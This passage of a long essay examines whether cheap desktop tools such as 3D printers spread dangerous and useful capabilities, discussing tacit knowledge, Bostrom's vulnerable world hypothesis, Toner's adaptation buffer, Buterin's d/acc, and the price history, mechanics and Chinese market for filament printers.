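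The formula also assumes the effort needed to acquire skill stays the same, but people often acquire skill by using the equipment. Someone who owns a cheap microscope can practise every night instead of waiting for a turn on a shared one. Suppose a task takes 30 units of effort for equipment and 70 for everything else. Free equipment alone cuts the total from 100 to 70. If the extra practice also halves the other 70, the total falls to 35, and the task becomes almost three times as easy instead of 1.43 times.

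More importantly, the formula leaves out how many people try, because it describes only one person's effort. Suppose 1,000 groups want an instrument, but only 50 can afford it and half of those learn to use it well, which makes 25 capable groups. A price cut then lets another 750 buy one. They have less training and fewer experienced colleagues, so only one in ten succeeds. There are now 100 capable groups, four times as many, even if the task is hardly any easier for each group. These numbers are invented, but they show how a capability can spread quickly even when most buyers fail.

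### Can machines and videos carry the skill?

The scholars who emphasise tacit knowledge mostly studied people who learned from papers, diagrams and visits. A beginner today can watch someone do the work on video, ask questions in an online forum, or buy a machine that does the difficult part. If these substitutes work well, cheap tools will spread capability faster than the older cases suggest.

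How well they work probably depends on the kind of knowledge. The position of the capacitor in Collins's laser was tacit only because nobody had thought to mention it, and a photograph would have shown it. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, describes a similar case in which Western scientists spent years failing to repeat a Russian measurement on sapphire crystals, and succeeded only after researchers from Glasgow and Moscow had visited each other. Yet Collins concluded that adding a little more information to published reports could help others repeat such experiments.

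Physical skill is harder to pass on this way. A video can show how a good technician holds a pipette, but viewers still have to train their own hands. A machine can remove the need for the skill altogether, as some 3D printers do by calibrating themselves. Steckler gives the military example of a Ukrainian company that sells AI guidance modules for $300 per drone. Research he cites found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. The pilots still had to know how to fly, and the strikes were not very precise, so the AI replaced only part of the skill.

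Collins thinks that some knowledge belongs to a community more than to any one person. People absorb this collective knowledge by living in a society, as Taber explains in a review of Collins's *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). It may include knowing which results other scientists will trust, or when a colleague's doubts justify a week's delay. The failures that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes are also hard to fix with better equipment, because a self-calibrating instrument doesn't make scientists less afraid to report a bad result.

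The price of equipment matters more where skill becomes easier to acquire or replace. In the earlier example, equipment took 30 of 100 units of effort. If videos and automation cut the other 70 units to 10, equipment would make up three-quarters of the remaining 40, and making it free would then produce a fourfold speed-up.

Sales figures cannot show whether this is happening because they count machines, not results. A better test would give beginners the same equipment and task, but teach some in person and give the others only written instructions, videos or software. If both groups succeeded about equally often, and could do so again a month later, personal contact would no longer be the bottleneck for that task. Trials of AI help for beginners use a similar design.

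Researchers could repeat Collins's study with a newer instrument and check whether laboratories with no connection to its inventors get it working as often as laboratories that know them. They could also measure the time between a machine's delivery and its owner's first reliable result. If that time shrinks from one model to the next among buyers with similar experience, manufacturers are probably building some of the skill into the machine. If it stays the same while ownership grows, newcomers are still learning most of that skill themselves.

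## If dangerous capabilities spread too: restrict, prepare or build defences

If cheap tools help more people produce useful results, they may also help more people do serious harm. The history of state weapons programmes suggests that most who tried would fail, but a high failure rate may give little protection once enough people can try.

### A bomb made from glass, metal and a battery

A nuclear weapon requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult to produce. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a scenario he calls "easy nukes", in which physicists in the 1930s found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. A government that learned of the discovery could ban nuclear physics, but the ban would make physicists wonder what the government was hiding,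 and some would work it out. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would keep some back. Bostrom expects many cities would be destroyed even if governments responded with police raids and constant surveillance.

Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. At present, states cannot reliably stop small groups from acting illegally, and countries cannot reliably solve problems they share. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

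Bostrom says it is "an open question" whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also accepts that a weapon can be dangerous without threatening civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but a single success would be enough to threaten civilisation if the same team could make something that killed billions.

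In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), a reply to Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson said he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups were becoming more destructive, whether with guns, poisons or computer attacks. He also warned against basing policy on extreme cases. The lack of data is a good reason to doubt that the danger is already growing, but it matters less to Bostrom's argument, which concerns a discovery nobody has made yet.

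### Forecasts about 3D printing

Johnston, Smith and Irwin (2018) apply this worry to 3D printing in *Additive Manufacturing in 2040*, a report for the research organisation RAND. They begin with an imagined attack in 2039 by a radical group that prints dozens of armed drones, though they concede that such a future "might not be likely". Their evidence came from 11 interviews and a workshop with 25 experts. The interviewees disagreed widely about what share of goods would be 3D-printed, with answers from 5% to about 50% for ten years ahead and from 5% to 90% for twenty. The ten-year forecasts are for 2027, and even the lowest will probably prove too high.

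Johnston and colleagues are more confident about the consequences than this range of answers justifies. They write, for instance, that printed weapons and other goods "will flood black markets". Their interviewees disagreed about how much skill a printer replaces. One said people could make very complex pieces "without any expertise needed", while another pointed out that "you can't hit print and get a combustion engine". The forecast about sanctions is more plausible because it concerns countries that already have engineers. Iran's airlines kept ageing aircraft flying for decades with smuggled or improvised parts, and printers could make such parts easier to produce.

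A team led by the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in California studied how 3D printing could affect nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and delivery systems. *WMD Capabilities Enabled by Additive Manufacturing* (Daase and colleagues, 2019) draws on interviews with specialists in companies and national laboratories, and on technical papers and patents. Domestic Preparedness reports that its projections run to 2030. According to Futurism's *WMDs on Demand*, one of the team's three main concerns was that a country with an existing weapons programme, such as North Korea, could increase its output. This is a much weaker claim than saying a hobbyist could build such a weapon. In its summary, the team calls 3D printing's role in international security "critical" but gives no probability for any outcome.

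In *3D Printing Weapons*, the trade blog Fabbaloo objected that the contributors seemed to be policy specialists with little experience of 3D printing, and that other machines could already do more harm. The first objection is hard to reconcile with the interviews and with the team's statement that its members include printing specialists. The second is stronger, because a forecast of harm from cheap printers needs to show what they add to the machine tools that workshops have owned for decades.

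### Owners multiplied by chance

A simple formula explains why cheap tools might be dangerous even if nearly everyone who misuses them fails:

expected successes = number of people able to try × chance that each succeeds

If 1,000 people own a tool and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of using it to cause a particular harm, the expected number of successes is 0.1, and the chance of at least one is roughly 10%. With 100,000 owners and the same individual chance, the expected number is 10, and at least one success is almost certain.

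The individual chance depends on whether a person wants to cause the harm, has the skill and avoids being stopped. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction regardless of the penalty. At exactly one in a million, 100,000 owners would include 0.1 such people on average, even before accounting for skill. A chance of 1 in 10,000 is therefore very pessimistic for mass destruction, but less so for crimes with ordinary motives such as money. One in a million of everyone on Earth is more than 8,000 people, which is why Bostrom's scenario requires a weapon that almost anyone could make.

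The formula can also mislead if the chance changes as the tool spreads. The first owners of a new instrument tend to be experts, and later ones usually know less. The table holds the chance at 1 in 10,000 for the first 1,000 owners and varies it for the next 99,000.

| Chance for each of the 99,000 newer owners | Expected successes, all owners | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (same as the first owners) | 10 | over 99.9% |
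| 1 in 100,000 | 1.1 | 66% |
| 1 in a million | 0.2 | 18% |
| None | 0.1 | 10% |

If new owners are a hundred times less likely than existing ones to cause harm, a hundredfold increase in owners only doubles the expected harm, so simply counting machines overstates the risk. But newcomers still add to the total unless their chance of success is zero, and that chance may not stay low, since better instructions and self-calibrating machines would raise it for everyone. Newcomers may also be easier to overlook, because hobbyists often work alone, while a scientist in a shared laboratory has colleagues who might notice something odd.

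### Controlling what every attempt needs

The best argument for restriction is that controlling an essential material lowers every machine owner's chance of success at once. If a control stops nine people in ten from getting the material, the expected number of successes falls from 10 to 1, however many machines there are. Nuclear weapons are the leading example. Only nine states have them, and Bostrom notes that no other group is believed ever to have had one. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* says this record required inspections, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It attributes the partial success of enforcement to a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium, and a cheap printer does not remove that bottleneck.

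Restrictions can also help when some people break them. The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention on a large scale, but *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* points out that only Syria has recently claimed to possess biological weapons, and that scientists could not admit to working on them. If weapons programmes depend on experienced people as much as the previous section suggests, a rule that makes the work shameful may hinder those programmes even where nobody can inspect the laboratories.

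How much a restriction hinders ordinary science depends on what it covers. Few laboratories need enriched uranium, but many use printers and circuit boards. Johnston and colleagues therefore prefer narrow controls on rare or dangerous materials. They warn that limiting the size and sophistication of printers to stop people making drones could also hold back aerospace companies and even shoemakers, and push research to other countries. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) raises the same problem for AI, where limits on access block good uses along with bad ones.

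Suppose a licence for a general-purpose tool requires two hours of paperwork from each of 100,000 buyers. Together they lose 200,000 hours, or about 100 years of full-time work. If one buyer in a million is dangerous, the group would include an average of 0.1 dangerous people. The licence is worth that time if such a person could kill millions with the tool and the check would catch them, but not if the tool adds nothing to what any machine shop can do.

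Checks on buyers also stop working if people can make the tool themselves. Johnston and colleagues expected this to happen once printers could produce nearly all of their own parts. If the materials are everywhere too, governments have nothing left to control except people. Bostrom describes an extreme version of such control, a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software monitors the recordings for suspicious activity. He calculates that it would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks, which he considers well known, but they are severe enough that restriction makes most sense where a capability still depends on a small number of suppliers or materials.

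### Using the time before a capability spreads

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner assumes that controls on a given capability will eventually fail. She proposes that governments use the "adaptation buffer", the time between a capability's first appearance in the most advanced AI models and its wide availability, to prepare, because people already know then what attackers will soon be able to do.

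She reasons that training the best AI model of the day keeps getting more expensive, while matching a fixed level of performance keeps getting cheaper. A task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. A government can watch the few organisations at the frontier, but to keep a fixed capability from spreading it would have to watch more people every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to monitor anyone with enough soil.

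The preparations she suggests are mostly familiar. Power and water companies could improve their computer security, and health authorities could stockpile protective equipment, monitor disease more closely and build the capacity to make vaccines quickly. Much of this would be useful even if no attack came. Bernardi and colleagues call the general approach societal adaptation, which means reducing the harm expected from a capability that has spread to a given extent.

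Whether there is enough time to prepare depends on the technology. Stratasys's founders applied for their patent in 1989, and Johnston and colleagues report that most printers were in industrial use until 2009, after which important patents expired and prices fell. That buffer lasted about twenty years. The US Army took twelve years to replace a fitness test, so if a buffer lasted only a couple of years, institutions that slow would have to start preparing before the capability existed.

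Starting early requires a forecast that people believe, but expert estimates of the future share of printed goods range from 5% to 90%. Toner hopes that trials measuring how much an AI model helps beginners with a dangerous task will give better warnings. She admits that the plan could still fail if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation far more dangerous, which would leave no buffer. If several threats arrived within a few years, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances".

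Toner would also lengthen the buffer with limited restrictions, such as a delay before companies release powerful models openly. Bostrom makes a similar suggestion for biology. A dangerous new technique might need specialised equipment and expertise for its first few years, and laboratories could screen their staff during that time. A restriction that will eventually fail can still be worth having if somebody uses the delay.

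### Spreading the means of defence

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants protective tools to spread faster than harmful ones. He set out the idea in *My techno-optimism* (2023) and updated it in *d/acc* (2025). D/acc stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". "Differential" means choosing which technologies to speed up, and "decentralized" means avoiding protection that depends on a powerful authority.

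Buterin's examples of defences include cheap air-quality monitors, rapid molecular tests, better ventilation and monitoring wastewater for disease. These work without anyone having to identify the attacker beforehand, and they also help against natural outbreaks. He therefore sees cheap tools as part of the solution, and he thinks central control brings its own dangers. He cites Bostrom's wearable cameras as an extreme case, and points out that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid was airborne. He also thinks delaying technology in general would do great harm, since better medicine, food and sanitation have saved so many lives.

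Defence has one clear disadvantage against attack, which is that an attacker may need to succeed only once, while a defence against disease works only if many people use it. Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 in which pocket air testers warn people to put on masks. Filtered air has already slowed the disease, and it dies out because 60% of people follow the advice.

A rough calculation shows why that percentage matters. Suppose that filtered air has cut the number of people each patient infects to 1.5, and that following the advice reduces a person's onward infections by 60%. If a share c of people follow it, the number becomes

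1.5 × (1 − 0.6c)

At 60% compliance the result is 0.96 and the outbreak shrinks, but at 30% it is 1.23 and the outbreak grows. This defence therefore depends on intensity of use, which tends to be lower in poorer countries. Ventilation has an advantage over personal testers because it protects everyone in a building, whether or not they remember to test themselves.

Defenders can work openly, buy in bulk and sell to a mass market, so their costs can fall with each doubling of production. Attackers who have to work in secret don't have a mass market. But many protective tools are hard to sell because most of the benefit goes to people who didn't pay for them. Buterin acknowledges that the leading projects in most of the fields he cares about are proprietary, and that open ones often need continuing outside support. Von Hippel's "diffusion shortfall" is a related problem.

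Some attacks may also have no good defence. Bostrom supports speeding up protective technology, but doubts that it would be enough on its own where protection is much harder to develop than destruction. He suggests nuclear weapons may be such a case.

The objection Buterin found most compelling came from people who expect very powerful AI within a few years, too soon for better air filters and vaccines to reach everyone. He replied that the law could first hold people liable for the harm their AI systems cause. If that were not enough, he would accept a mechanism for cutting the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies approved their continued use every week. People would use that time to build defences. He calls both measures temporary because he expects that a laptop will probably be able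 to do in about five years what a supercomputer can do today. The chip restriction would not cover consumer computers, so it would work only while the most dangerous systems still need industrial hardware.

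## 3D printers and other desktop machines

The filament printer has fallen furthest in price of the machines that were confined to factories and laboratories around 1990. Stratasys asked $130,000 for an early model. In August 2026, the best-selling printer in the official JD.com shop of Creality, a Chinese manufacturer, cost 1,899 yuan (about $270), according to *国产消费级3D打印，拿下全球9成份额* (2026), a report by the financial news outlet 财联社. The Stratasys machine cost nearly 500 times as much, before allowing for inflation. Both machines build plastic parts by the same method, so this comparison is fairer than most comparisons of old and new equipment.

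### How a filament printer works

A filament printer works rather like a glue gun that a computer moves around. Its motion system moves the nozzle and the build plate relative to each other in three directions, usually with belts, screws and stepper motors. A stepper motor turns by a fixed angle for each electrical pulse. A common type takes 200 steps per turn, and its driver circuit divides each step into 16. If one turn moves the belt 40 mm, each pulse moves the nozzle

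40 mm / (200 × 16) = 0.0125 mm

Most cheap printers do not check the nozzle's actual position. If the nozzle hits something and the motor misses a few steps, every later layer comes out shifted.

Another motor pushes the plastic filament, usually 1.75 mm thick, into the hot end, where a heated metal block melts it and it comes out through a hole about 0.4 mm wide. A typical printed line is 0.45 mm wide and 0.2 mm high, so printing at 100 mm per second uses 0.45 × 0.2 × 100 = 9 cubic millimetres of plastic every second. A basic hot end cannot melt much more than that, so a faster printer needs a better hot end as well as better motors.

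Before printing, the user runs slicing software, which cuts the 3D model into layers, works out the nozzle's path for each one and sets the speed, temperature and flow of plastic. It also adds temporary supports under any part that would otherwise hang in mid-air. The printer's firmware, the software on its circuit board, turns the slicer's instructions into motor pulses and keeps the heaters at the right temperature.

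Although the motors move in steps of about a hundredth of a millimetre, finished parts are often off by one or two tenths of a millimetre. The plastic causes most of the error. The nozzle can't draw anything much narrower than its hole, and it rounds off sharp corners. Plastic also shrinks as it cools. A 100 mm part that shrinks by 0.5% comes out half a millimetre short unless the software allows for it, and uneven shrinkage can lift the part's corners off the plate. The volume of plastic delivered also depends on the square of the filament's diameter, so filament that is 0.05 mm too thick delivers about 6% too much.

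The strength of a printed part depends on the direction of the load. Each new line of molten plastic has only a few seconds to reheat the layer below enough for the long molecules in both to tangle together. The bond is usually weaker than the plastic itself, and the rounded lines leave small gaps between them. A hook printed upright may snap between two layers under a weight that the same hook would hold if it were printed lying down. A heated enclosure improves the bond and reduces warping, but raises the printer's price.

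### From $130,000 to under $300

In 2005 Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath in England, started the RepRap project. Its volunteers published their designs, and an owner could print plastic parts for somebody else's machine. Builders still had to get the motors, rods and electronics from suppliers. *History of desktop 3D printing* (Darwin's Theories Blog, 2026) describes how its writer ordered parts for a RepRap, failed to get all of them, found the assembly intimidating and shelved the project.

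The Crumps' patent ran out in 2009, the usual 20 years after filing. RepRap was already four years old by then, although Tom's Hardware's *'Open hardware desktop 3D printing is dead'* claims that open-source printing couldn't begin until Stratasys's patents started to expire. The patents did more to stop people selling printers than designing them. In 2009 MakerBot, a New York company, began selling kits based on RepRap's work, priced at a little under $1,000.

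Josef Prusa, a Czech economics student, worked with others to simplify the RepRap design until people could build a printer in a weekend. Strangers started asking him for parts. According to Make Things' *Why is Open Source Hardware not working for 3D printers?*, he left university, borrowed about €10,000 from his father and sold kits from a basement in Prague. His company, Prusa Research, now employs about 1,100 people. Because the designs were open, others could copy them. Nine months after Prusa's MK2 came out, a YouTube series showed how to build a cheap clone.

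| Year | Machine | Approximate price | What the buyer received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1990s | Early Stratasys model | $130,000 | Industrial machine |
| 2009 | MakerBot Cupcake | Under $1,000 | Kit |
| 2012 | MakerBot Replicator 2 | $2,200 | Assembled printer |
| 2017 | Prusa i3 MK3 | $750 | Kit |
| 2018 | Creality Ender 3 | $200 | Partly assembled printer |
| 2022 | Bambu Lab X1 Carbon | $1,200 | Printer that calibrates itself |
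| 2023 | Bambu Lab A1 | $400 | Printer that calibrates itself |
| 2026 | Creality i7 | $270 (price in China) | Printer that calibrates itself |

Most of the drop in price had happened by 2009, before cheap printers sold in large numbers. The drop therefore came from RepRap's much simpler design rather than from the experience gained through production that Wright's law describes. Volume production later made the simpler machine cheaper and better.

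The lowest price for a machine can be misleading. The Ender 3 cost about $200, but a new owner could spend weeks tightening belts, levelling the plate and trying different temperatures before it printed reliably. At $20 an hour, 40 hours of this work would cost $800, four times the price of the printer. Hobbyists who enjoyed the work didn't count their time as an expense, which partly explains why the machine sold so well among them.

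### Moving the skill into the machine

Former engineers from the drone maker DJI founded Bambu Lab in Shenzhen in 2020, and the company released its first printer in 2022. Its main achievement was to automate much of the tuning that owners had done themselves.

Vibration compensation is a good example. When the nozzle turns a corner quickly, the machine keeps shaking for a moment and leaves ripples on the surface of the part. At 100 mm per second, a machine that shakes 50 times a second leaves ripples 2 mm apart. Owners used to get rid of them by printing slowly. Vibration compensation, also called input shaping, splits each push from the motors into two halves and delays the second by half a vibration. If the first half sets off a vibration

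a × cos(2πft)

where a is its size, f its frequency and t the time, the second half sets off

a × cos(2πft − π) = −a × cos(2πft)

and the two cancel. At 50 vibrations a second the delay is a hundredth of a second. Real machines lose a little energy in that time, so the firmware makes the second push slightly smaller.

The firmware needs a value for the frequency, which depends on the frame, the belts and the weight they carry. Engineers had used the method on cranes and robot arms for decades. The free firmware Klipper brought it to hobbyists' printers around 2020, but the owner typically had to attach a motion sensor, run a test and edit a settings file. Bambu Lab built the sensors into its printers and automated the test.

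Levelling a 3D printer's plate used to take practice. The nozzle has to travel about 0.2 mm above the plate for the first layer. If one corner is 0.2 mm too high, the nozzle scrapes it, and if another is too low, the plastic doesn't stick there. Owners turned screws under the plate and slid a sheet of paper beneath the nozzle to feel the gap. Newer printers measure the plate's height at many points, then raise and lower the nozzle to follow the surface. Bambu Lab also puts a chip in its filament spools so the printer can choose settings to suit the plastic.

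Ronacher (2023), a software developer who says he does not enjoy tinkering with hardware, describes in a blog post setting up a Bambu Lab A1 in about 15 minutes. At the time, one Prusa MK4 cost as much as three A1s. According to Hackaday's *Josef Prusa Warns Open Hardware 3D Printing Is Dead*, only a few years earlier buyers had to choose between a full-featured printer for close to $1,000 and a stripped-down clone for half as much. One enthusiastic owner's account is weak evidence, but the features he describes are now standard on cheap machines. The sceptics' argument about tacit knowledge is now weak when applied to running a printer.

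Most new owners of 3D printers can't design parts, which is a different skill from printing them. Tan Wenjie, the founder of a Chinese 3D printing resource site, told 财联社 that ordinary users can't make their own models and need ready-made ones. According to company figures reported in Tom's Hardware's *Bambu Lab overtakes Creality as the world's top-selling budget 3D printer brand*, Bambu Lab's model-sharing site, MakerWorld, offers nearly three million models and had about 10 million monthly users at the end of 2025. Bambu Lab spends several hundred million yuan a year supporting the people who design the models.

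AI now does some of this work. At Bambu Lab's shop in Shenzhen, customers can generate a 3D model with AI and watch a machine print it, according to 央视财经's *出口暴涨116.6%！国产“新顶流” 全球爆单* (2026). A replacement gear is harder to make than a figurine, which only has to look right. The gear has to fit a particular shaft and survive the load, so someone still needs to measure the old one, choose a plastic and decide which way the layers should run.

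### Who is buying them

The market research company CONTEXT sorts 3D printers into four price classes. Its *Quarterly Global Industrial 3D Printer Shipments Surge* (2026) compares the first quarter of 2026 with the same quarter of 2025. Dividing revenue growth by unit growth gives the change in revenue per machine.

| Price class | Units | Revenue | Revenue per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry-level (below $2,500) | +39% | +54% | +11% |
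| Professional ($2,500 to $20,000) | −22% | −31% | −12% |
| Midrange ($20,000 to $100,000) | −6% | no figure | no figure |
| Industrial (above $100,000) | +18% | +23% | +4% |

Entry-level machines brought in 54% of all revenue from 3D printers that quarter. Many of their new buyers seem to have come from the professional class of printers, where sales of filament models have collapsed. CONTEXT's *Quarterly Industrial 3D Printer Shipments Rebound Amid Continued Record-Breaking Entry-Level Growth* (2026) calls this the "Bambu effect". The average entry-level buyer also spent more than they would have a year earlier, even though very cheap machines were easy to find. Apparently, as features got cheaper, many people bought printers with more of them, such as printing in several colours.

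The growth is more impressive because the first quarter of 2025 was itself unusually busy. Entry-level shipments passed a million that quarter, up 15%, and CONTEXT attributed almost all of the rise to people buying before new American tariffs took effect (Schwaar, 2025, *Why Bambu Lab's Sub‑$3K Printers Are Crushing Industrial FDMs*).

China's customs figures give an idea of what a typical machine is worth. According to *Asia AM Watch*, the country exported 5.03 million 3D printers in 2025, with a total value of 11.36 billion yuan, or about $1.6 billion. The average is

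$1.6 billion / 5.03 million = about $318

This is the value at the Chinese border, before tariffs, delivery within the buyer's country and the retailer's margin. A typical desktop printer is probably worth less. Stevenson (2026), in *Chinese 3D Printer Exports Surge 90% in First Half of 2026*, reports that parts made up 11% of export revenue in that period. If the 2025 total included a similar share of parts, the average machine was worth about $283. A few expensive machines also pull up the average. China exported 760 industrial metal printers in the first half of 2026, at an average of over $60,000 each, and these made up at least 3% of the total value.

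Figures for export growth in early 2026 conflict. Some English-language coverage put the rise at 44.7% for January to April, while other reports gave about 90% for January to June. CGTN's *90% market share! China's high-performing 3D printers win global fans* (2026) has the same four-month total, 2.46 million, but no growth rate. *产销两旺出口高增 3D打印进入快速发展阶段* (王 and 刘, 2026) gives a rise of 100.3%, citing the customs administration.

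The higher figure, 100.3%, is the right one. China exported 1.902 million printers in the first half of 2025. If exports rose 100.3% to 2.46 million, the first four months of 2025 accounted for 1.23 million of that total and May and June for 0.67 million, a steady monthly rate. A rise of 44.7% would mean 1.70 million in the first four months and only 0.2 million in the next two.

| Period | Printers exported | Change from a year earlier | Average value |
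|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5.03 million | +33% | 2,260 yuan |
| January–April 2026 | 2.46 million | +100.3% | 2,480 yuan |
| January–June 2026 | 3.62 million | +90.2% | 2,660 yuan |
| January–October 2026 | 6.81 million | +95.3% | no figure |

The ten-month total comes from 央视新闻's *产销两旺 我国3D打印产业跑出“加速度”* (2026), which also reports that the value of exports more than doubled. One Shenzhen factory makes over 100,000 printers a month. At that rate, it makes more printers in five days than the 15,839 machines Stratasys had shipped by 2011.

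Customs figures have grown much faster than CONTEXT's count of entry-level shipments. Customs officers count machines as they leave China, while CONTEXT tries to count deliveries to customers. Printers in transit or in foreign warehouses could explain part of the gap, as could small brands that CONTEXT misses. If stock is piling up, export growth overstates how fast people are getting printers.

Not every printer goes to a new owner. About 1.95 million went to the United States in 2025, roughly one for every 70 households, but some replaced older machines and others went to print farms, which run large numbers of printers to fill orders. Tan estimates that China has several thousand farms with about 300,000 machines in total. The largest known farm has 15,000. All of these are consumer printers, so cheap machines are also creating a new kind of factory that benefits from economies of scale,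 as traditional factories do.

### How close they come to industrial machines

Wohlers Associates, a consultancy that has followed the industry for decades, concludes in *Impact of Low-cost 3D Printer on the Additive Manufacturing Market* that many printers costing less than $10,000, and often less than $1,000, now approach industrial machines in print quality and part strength, and sometimes surpass them. If it is right, the price of a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of ten to a hundred.

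Its evidence comes largely from what companies buy. In 2024, revenue from selling and servicing printers fell by 1.5%, while revenue from materials rose by 20.1%. People were evidently printing more while spending less on machines, which is consistent with a switch to cheap printers, but also with companies making more use of the machines they already had. When Wohlers asked hundreds of service providers and other users which plastic-printing machines they owned, Bambu Lab had the largest share at 13%, followed by Stratasys, 3D Systems and Creality at 11% each. Filament for cheap printers can cost as little as a twentieth of the price of the industrial equivalent.

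Purchases are an imperfect measure of quality. A manager can often buy a $1,000 printer from petty cash, but a $100,000 one has to be included in the annual budget, which high interest rates made harder. In the same research, 62% of respondents said they were considering an industrial printer for 2025, compared with 17% for a desktop one. Sales of industrial machines then recovered, growing 18% in the first quarter of 2026, which suggests that cheap printers cannot do everything industrial ones do.

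Many industrial printers fuse metal or nylon powder with lasers, which no $300 machine does. Chinese phone makers use them to make titanium hinges. Even for ordinary plastic parts, an aircraft company wants to know that the thousandth bracket will be as strong as the first, and a single good print cannot show that. The case that cheap printers nearly match industrial ones is strongest for prototypes, jigs and brackets, where a company can reprint a bad part.

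Running costs limit how much money cheaper printers save. According to a printer company's representative, the filament and other supplies a typical printer uses each year cost about as much as the machine itself. At that rate, a $270 printer would cost $1,620 over five years, including $1,350 for supplies but not counting anyone's time. Making the printer free would cut the total by only a sixth, so further price cuts will matter much less than the earlier ones did.

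### Chinese factories and open designs

Chinese companies made more than 90% of the entry-level printers shipped in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, Bambu Lab, Creality, Elegoo and Anycubic, all based in Shenzhen, together accounted for 88%. They can get nearly every component for a cheap printer in China. For industrial machines, however, Chinese manufacturers still import many of the best lasers and the optical parts that steer them.

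In July 2025 Josef Prusa said that open hardware in desktop 3D printing was dead, and blamed Chinese subsidies and patents. He argues that grants, tax breaks and cheap loans have let Chinese companies undercut everyone else since China's government made 3D printing a strategic industry in 2020. Patent applications from four of these companies rose from 40 in 2019 to 650 in 2022. Prusa thinks many of these cover small variations on designs that hobbyists had already published.

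A published design should defeat a later patent on the same idea, but someone has to pay to challenge the patent. Prusa puts the cost of filing a patent in China at $125 and the cost of overturning one at $12,000 to $75,000. At those rates, filing 650 applications would cost about $81,000, and overturning 650 patents would cost at least $7.8 million. A small company would need to challenge only the patents used against it, but even a few challenges could ruin it.

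His best-known example is weaker than it first seemed. Anycubic had applied for a US patent on a device that switches between filaments, and Prusa says the device is essentially his company's own early design. The patent number given in Fabbaloo's *Josef Průša Declares Open Hardware Desktop 3D Printing “Dead”* (2025), US20250144881, belongs to a published application, which an examiner could still reject, although both Fabbaloo and Tom's Hardware reported that Anycubic had received a patent.

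Others accept that open printers are losing ground but give different reasons. Fabbaloo's *Is Open Hardware in 3D Printing Losing Ground to Commercial Systems?* (2025) compares them with paper printers, which hardly anyone designs at home because good ones are already so cheap. In *A reply to Josef Průša* (2023), the hardware designer Thea argues that any successful product attracts clones whatever its licence, and that clones help by making spare parts and improvements easier to find. Her follow-up, *Prusa has learned nothing*, says the company misunderstands why it has struggled to compete. Subsidies do not explain why Prusa's own machines were slow to match what Bambu Lab offered in 2022.

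A count of 650 patent applications can't show whether they represent abuse, real research or both. Bambu Lab's advances in ease of use suggest that at least some of the work was research. Subsidies probably helped Chinese companies grow, but Prusa's suspicion that they sell some printers at cost is unconfirmed.

Prusa Research had itself begun to withhold designs, including the electronics of its MK4. In December 2025 it released design files for its CORE One printer under a new licence. The licence forbids commercial use without a separate agreement, according to Fabbaloo's *The Open Source Community Continues to Criticize Prusa Research’s OCL* (2026). Prusa Research argues that anyone who downloads the files and then patents the design would be in breach of contract. Weinberg (2026) replies that copyright does not cover the functional parts of a machine, so a licence cannot take away competitors'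 existing freedom to copy them.

Prusa is largely right about the companies that dominate sales, but hobbyists still publish designs such as the Voron, a fast printer that people build from standard parts. It usually costs more than a comparable commercial machine and takes much more work. Closed designs have not slowed the spread of printing, since far more people own a printer now than when the leading models were open. But they make printers harder to alter, which matters to von Hippel's user inventors and to laboratories that convert printers into pipetting robots.

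Because supply is concentrated in four companies, a government could also try to make them change their firmware or stop selling to certain buyers. This would affect new machines much more than the millions already in use, and a determined buyer could still build a printer from motors, belts and free software.

### Mills, lasers and parts by post

A milling machine cuts a part out of a solid block with a spinning tool. It can cut aluminium, and the parts it makes have no layers that can pull apart. Small hobby mills start at around $200, but one that cuts aluminium well usually costs between $2,500 and $7,000.

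Mills still cost more than printers because they need a stiff frame. A printer's nozzle barely touches the part, while a milling tool pushes hard against it. If the tool meets a sideways force of 50 newtons, about the weight of a 5 kg bag, a frame that bends by one micrometre per newton puts the cut 0.05 mm out of place. A frame ten times as stiff reduces the error to 0.005 mm. Stiffness requires heavy castings and good rails, and better software can't replace them. The user must also clamp the block securely and choose the right tool, speed and depth of cut, because a mistake can break the tool or throw the part across the room.

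Laser cutters are easier to use. Small ones that cut thin plywood and card cost roughly $200 to $1,000, and desktop machines that also cut clear acrylic mostly cost $500 to $5,000. Tom's Hardware's *Tariff fears caused a surge in entry-level 3D printer sales* places the laser version of Bambu Lab's H2D printer just above the $2,500 limit of the entry-level class. The owner also needs ventilation for the fumes, eye protection and someone to watch for fires. Cutting sheet metal generally requires a much more powerful machine.

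People who need such a machine only occasionally can order the part online instead, and it often arrives within a week or two. JLC, a Chinese company that began with circuit boards, had 1,355 3D printers at the end of 2025, which had cost it 170 million yuan, or about $18,000 each. Its customers can order parts in metal, nylon or resin. A small plastic part often costs a few dollars plus postage, and American services that laser-cut metal commonly have a minimum order of around $30.

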